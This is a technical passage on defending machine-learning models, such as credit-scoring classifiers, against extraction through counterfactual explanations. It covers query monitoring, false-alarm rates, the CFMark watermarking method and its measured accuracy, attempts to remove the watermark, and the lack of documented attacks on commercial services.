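Some attacks produce recognisable sequences of queries. Repeated halving sends points along a straight line, each at the midpoint of the segment that still contains the boundary crossing, and the attack on trees queries the centres of smaller and smaller boxes. An attacker using DualCF sends back the exact counterfactual that the service has just returned. PRADA, a published detector, checks for unusual distributions of queries. A provider that suspects an attack can slow the account down, ask for identification, or refuse further explanations.

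These signals are easy to confuse with ordinary use. An honest applicant who follows the lender's advice also comes back with the recommended income and debt, though usually months later. An attacker can imitate such an applicant by waiting, slightly changing each query, or using another account.

An attacker who submits a single batch of realistic applicants leaves no telltale sequence of queries. Oksuz and colleagues note that counterfactual extraction with few queries can resemble legitimate use, and they classify the evidence for query limits and auditing as partial or indirect. They report no measurement of how much monitoring reduces the fidelity of copies made from counterfactuals.

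The main drawback for users is false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and the monitor flags 90 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 honest users. Blocking every flagged account would deny those honest users explanations, and reviewing each one by hand would be expensive.

### Watermarking the counterfactuals

A watermark doesn't reduce what an attacker learns. Its purpose is to let the provider show later that someone trained a model on its counterfactuals. Guo and colleagues' method, CFMark, adds a small change $\theta$ to each counterfactual $c$, with a limit on how far any feature can move. The provider chooses the changes by simulating two models. One is a copy trained on the marked counterfactuals, with approval probability $s_1$, and the other is an innocent model that never saw them, with approval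 probability $s_2$. For each counterfactual, CFMark tries to maximise

$$\lambda_1 \log\frac{s_1(c+\theta)}{s_1(c)} - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL} - \lambda_3 \log\frac{s_2(c+\theta)}{s_2(c)}.$$

The first term makes the copy more confident about marked counterfactuals than about unmarked ones. The KL term measures how much the mark changes the provider's prediction, and the last term penalises marks that also make the innocent model more confident.

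To test a suspect model, the provider submits the marked and unmarked versions of many counterfactuals to it and compares the probabilities it returns. CFMark flags the model as a copy if the probabilities for the marked versions are higher by more than a set margin, with a p-value below 0.05.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,800 models. Two-thirds were trained on marked counterfactuals, using either ordinary training or DualCF, and the rest only on queries and the target's answers. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of copies that the test detects.

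| Dataset | C-CHVAE | DiCE | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Credit card | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Home equity | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Business loans | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The test's average score is about 0.89, but flagging every model as stolen would score 0.80, because two-thirds of the models were stolen. The test scores well below 0.80 for C-CHVAE on credit-card data and only slightly above it for Growing Spheres on business loans.

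False accusations matter more to a provider considering legal action. On the credit-card data with DiCE, CFMark without its last term detected all the copies but also wrongly flagged 48 of the 50 models trained without marked counterfactuals. With the term at full strength, it flagged none of the 50. Even if those 50 models were fully independent, the true false-accusation rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

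The watermark made counterfactuals slightly worse for users on average, reducing the share that were valid by about 1.3 percent and increasing the size of the suggested changes by 1.6 percent. The worst case was C-CHVAE on the home-equity data, where validity fell from 100 to 94 percent, so about one applicant in 17 could follow the watermarked advice and still be refused. The provider could avoid this by checking each watermarked counterfactual before sending it.

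The researchers also tried to remove the watermark from copies of the credit-card model. Further training left the detection rate almost perfect. After they pruned a copy by removing about 60 percent of its weights, the detection rate was still above 75 percent, and the copy agreed less with the target.

The CFMark experiments didn't include a surrogate trained with clamping. CFMark relies on the copy becoming more confident at the marked points, and clamping doesn't reward a surrogate for confidence above 50 percent there, so the signal might be weaker.

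The test also needs access to the suspect model's probabilities. Aïvodji and colleagues explain that a provider can detect a watermark if the attacker lets the public query the copy. The provider may never get to query a copy that a rival uses privately to screen its own borrowers, and it won't get to query one that someone uses offline to prepare adversarial examples.

### Attacks on commercial services

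Oksuz and colleagues, whose review includes work up to August 2026, describe no case of anyone copying a deployed commercial model through its counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues, Dissanayake and Dutta, and Ezzeddine and colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves.

The review does include an attack on commercial services that uses another kind of explanation. Luo and colleagues used services from Google, Microsoft and IBM to show that an attacker can reconstruct a customer's private input from Shapley values, the feature contributions that SHAP estimates. This attack doesn't copy the model, but it shows that explanations from real services can leak private information.

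The lack of documented cases may partly reflect how few services there are to attack. Guo and colleagues write that practical systems still make limited use of counterfactual explanations, and name the risk of model extraction as one of the obstacles. Theft could also go unnoticed, because an attacker who keeps the copy private has no reason to report it, and applicants who pool their letters send the lender no unusual queries.
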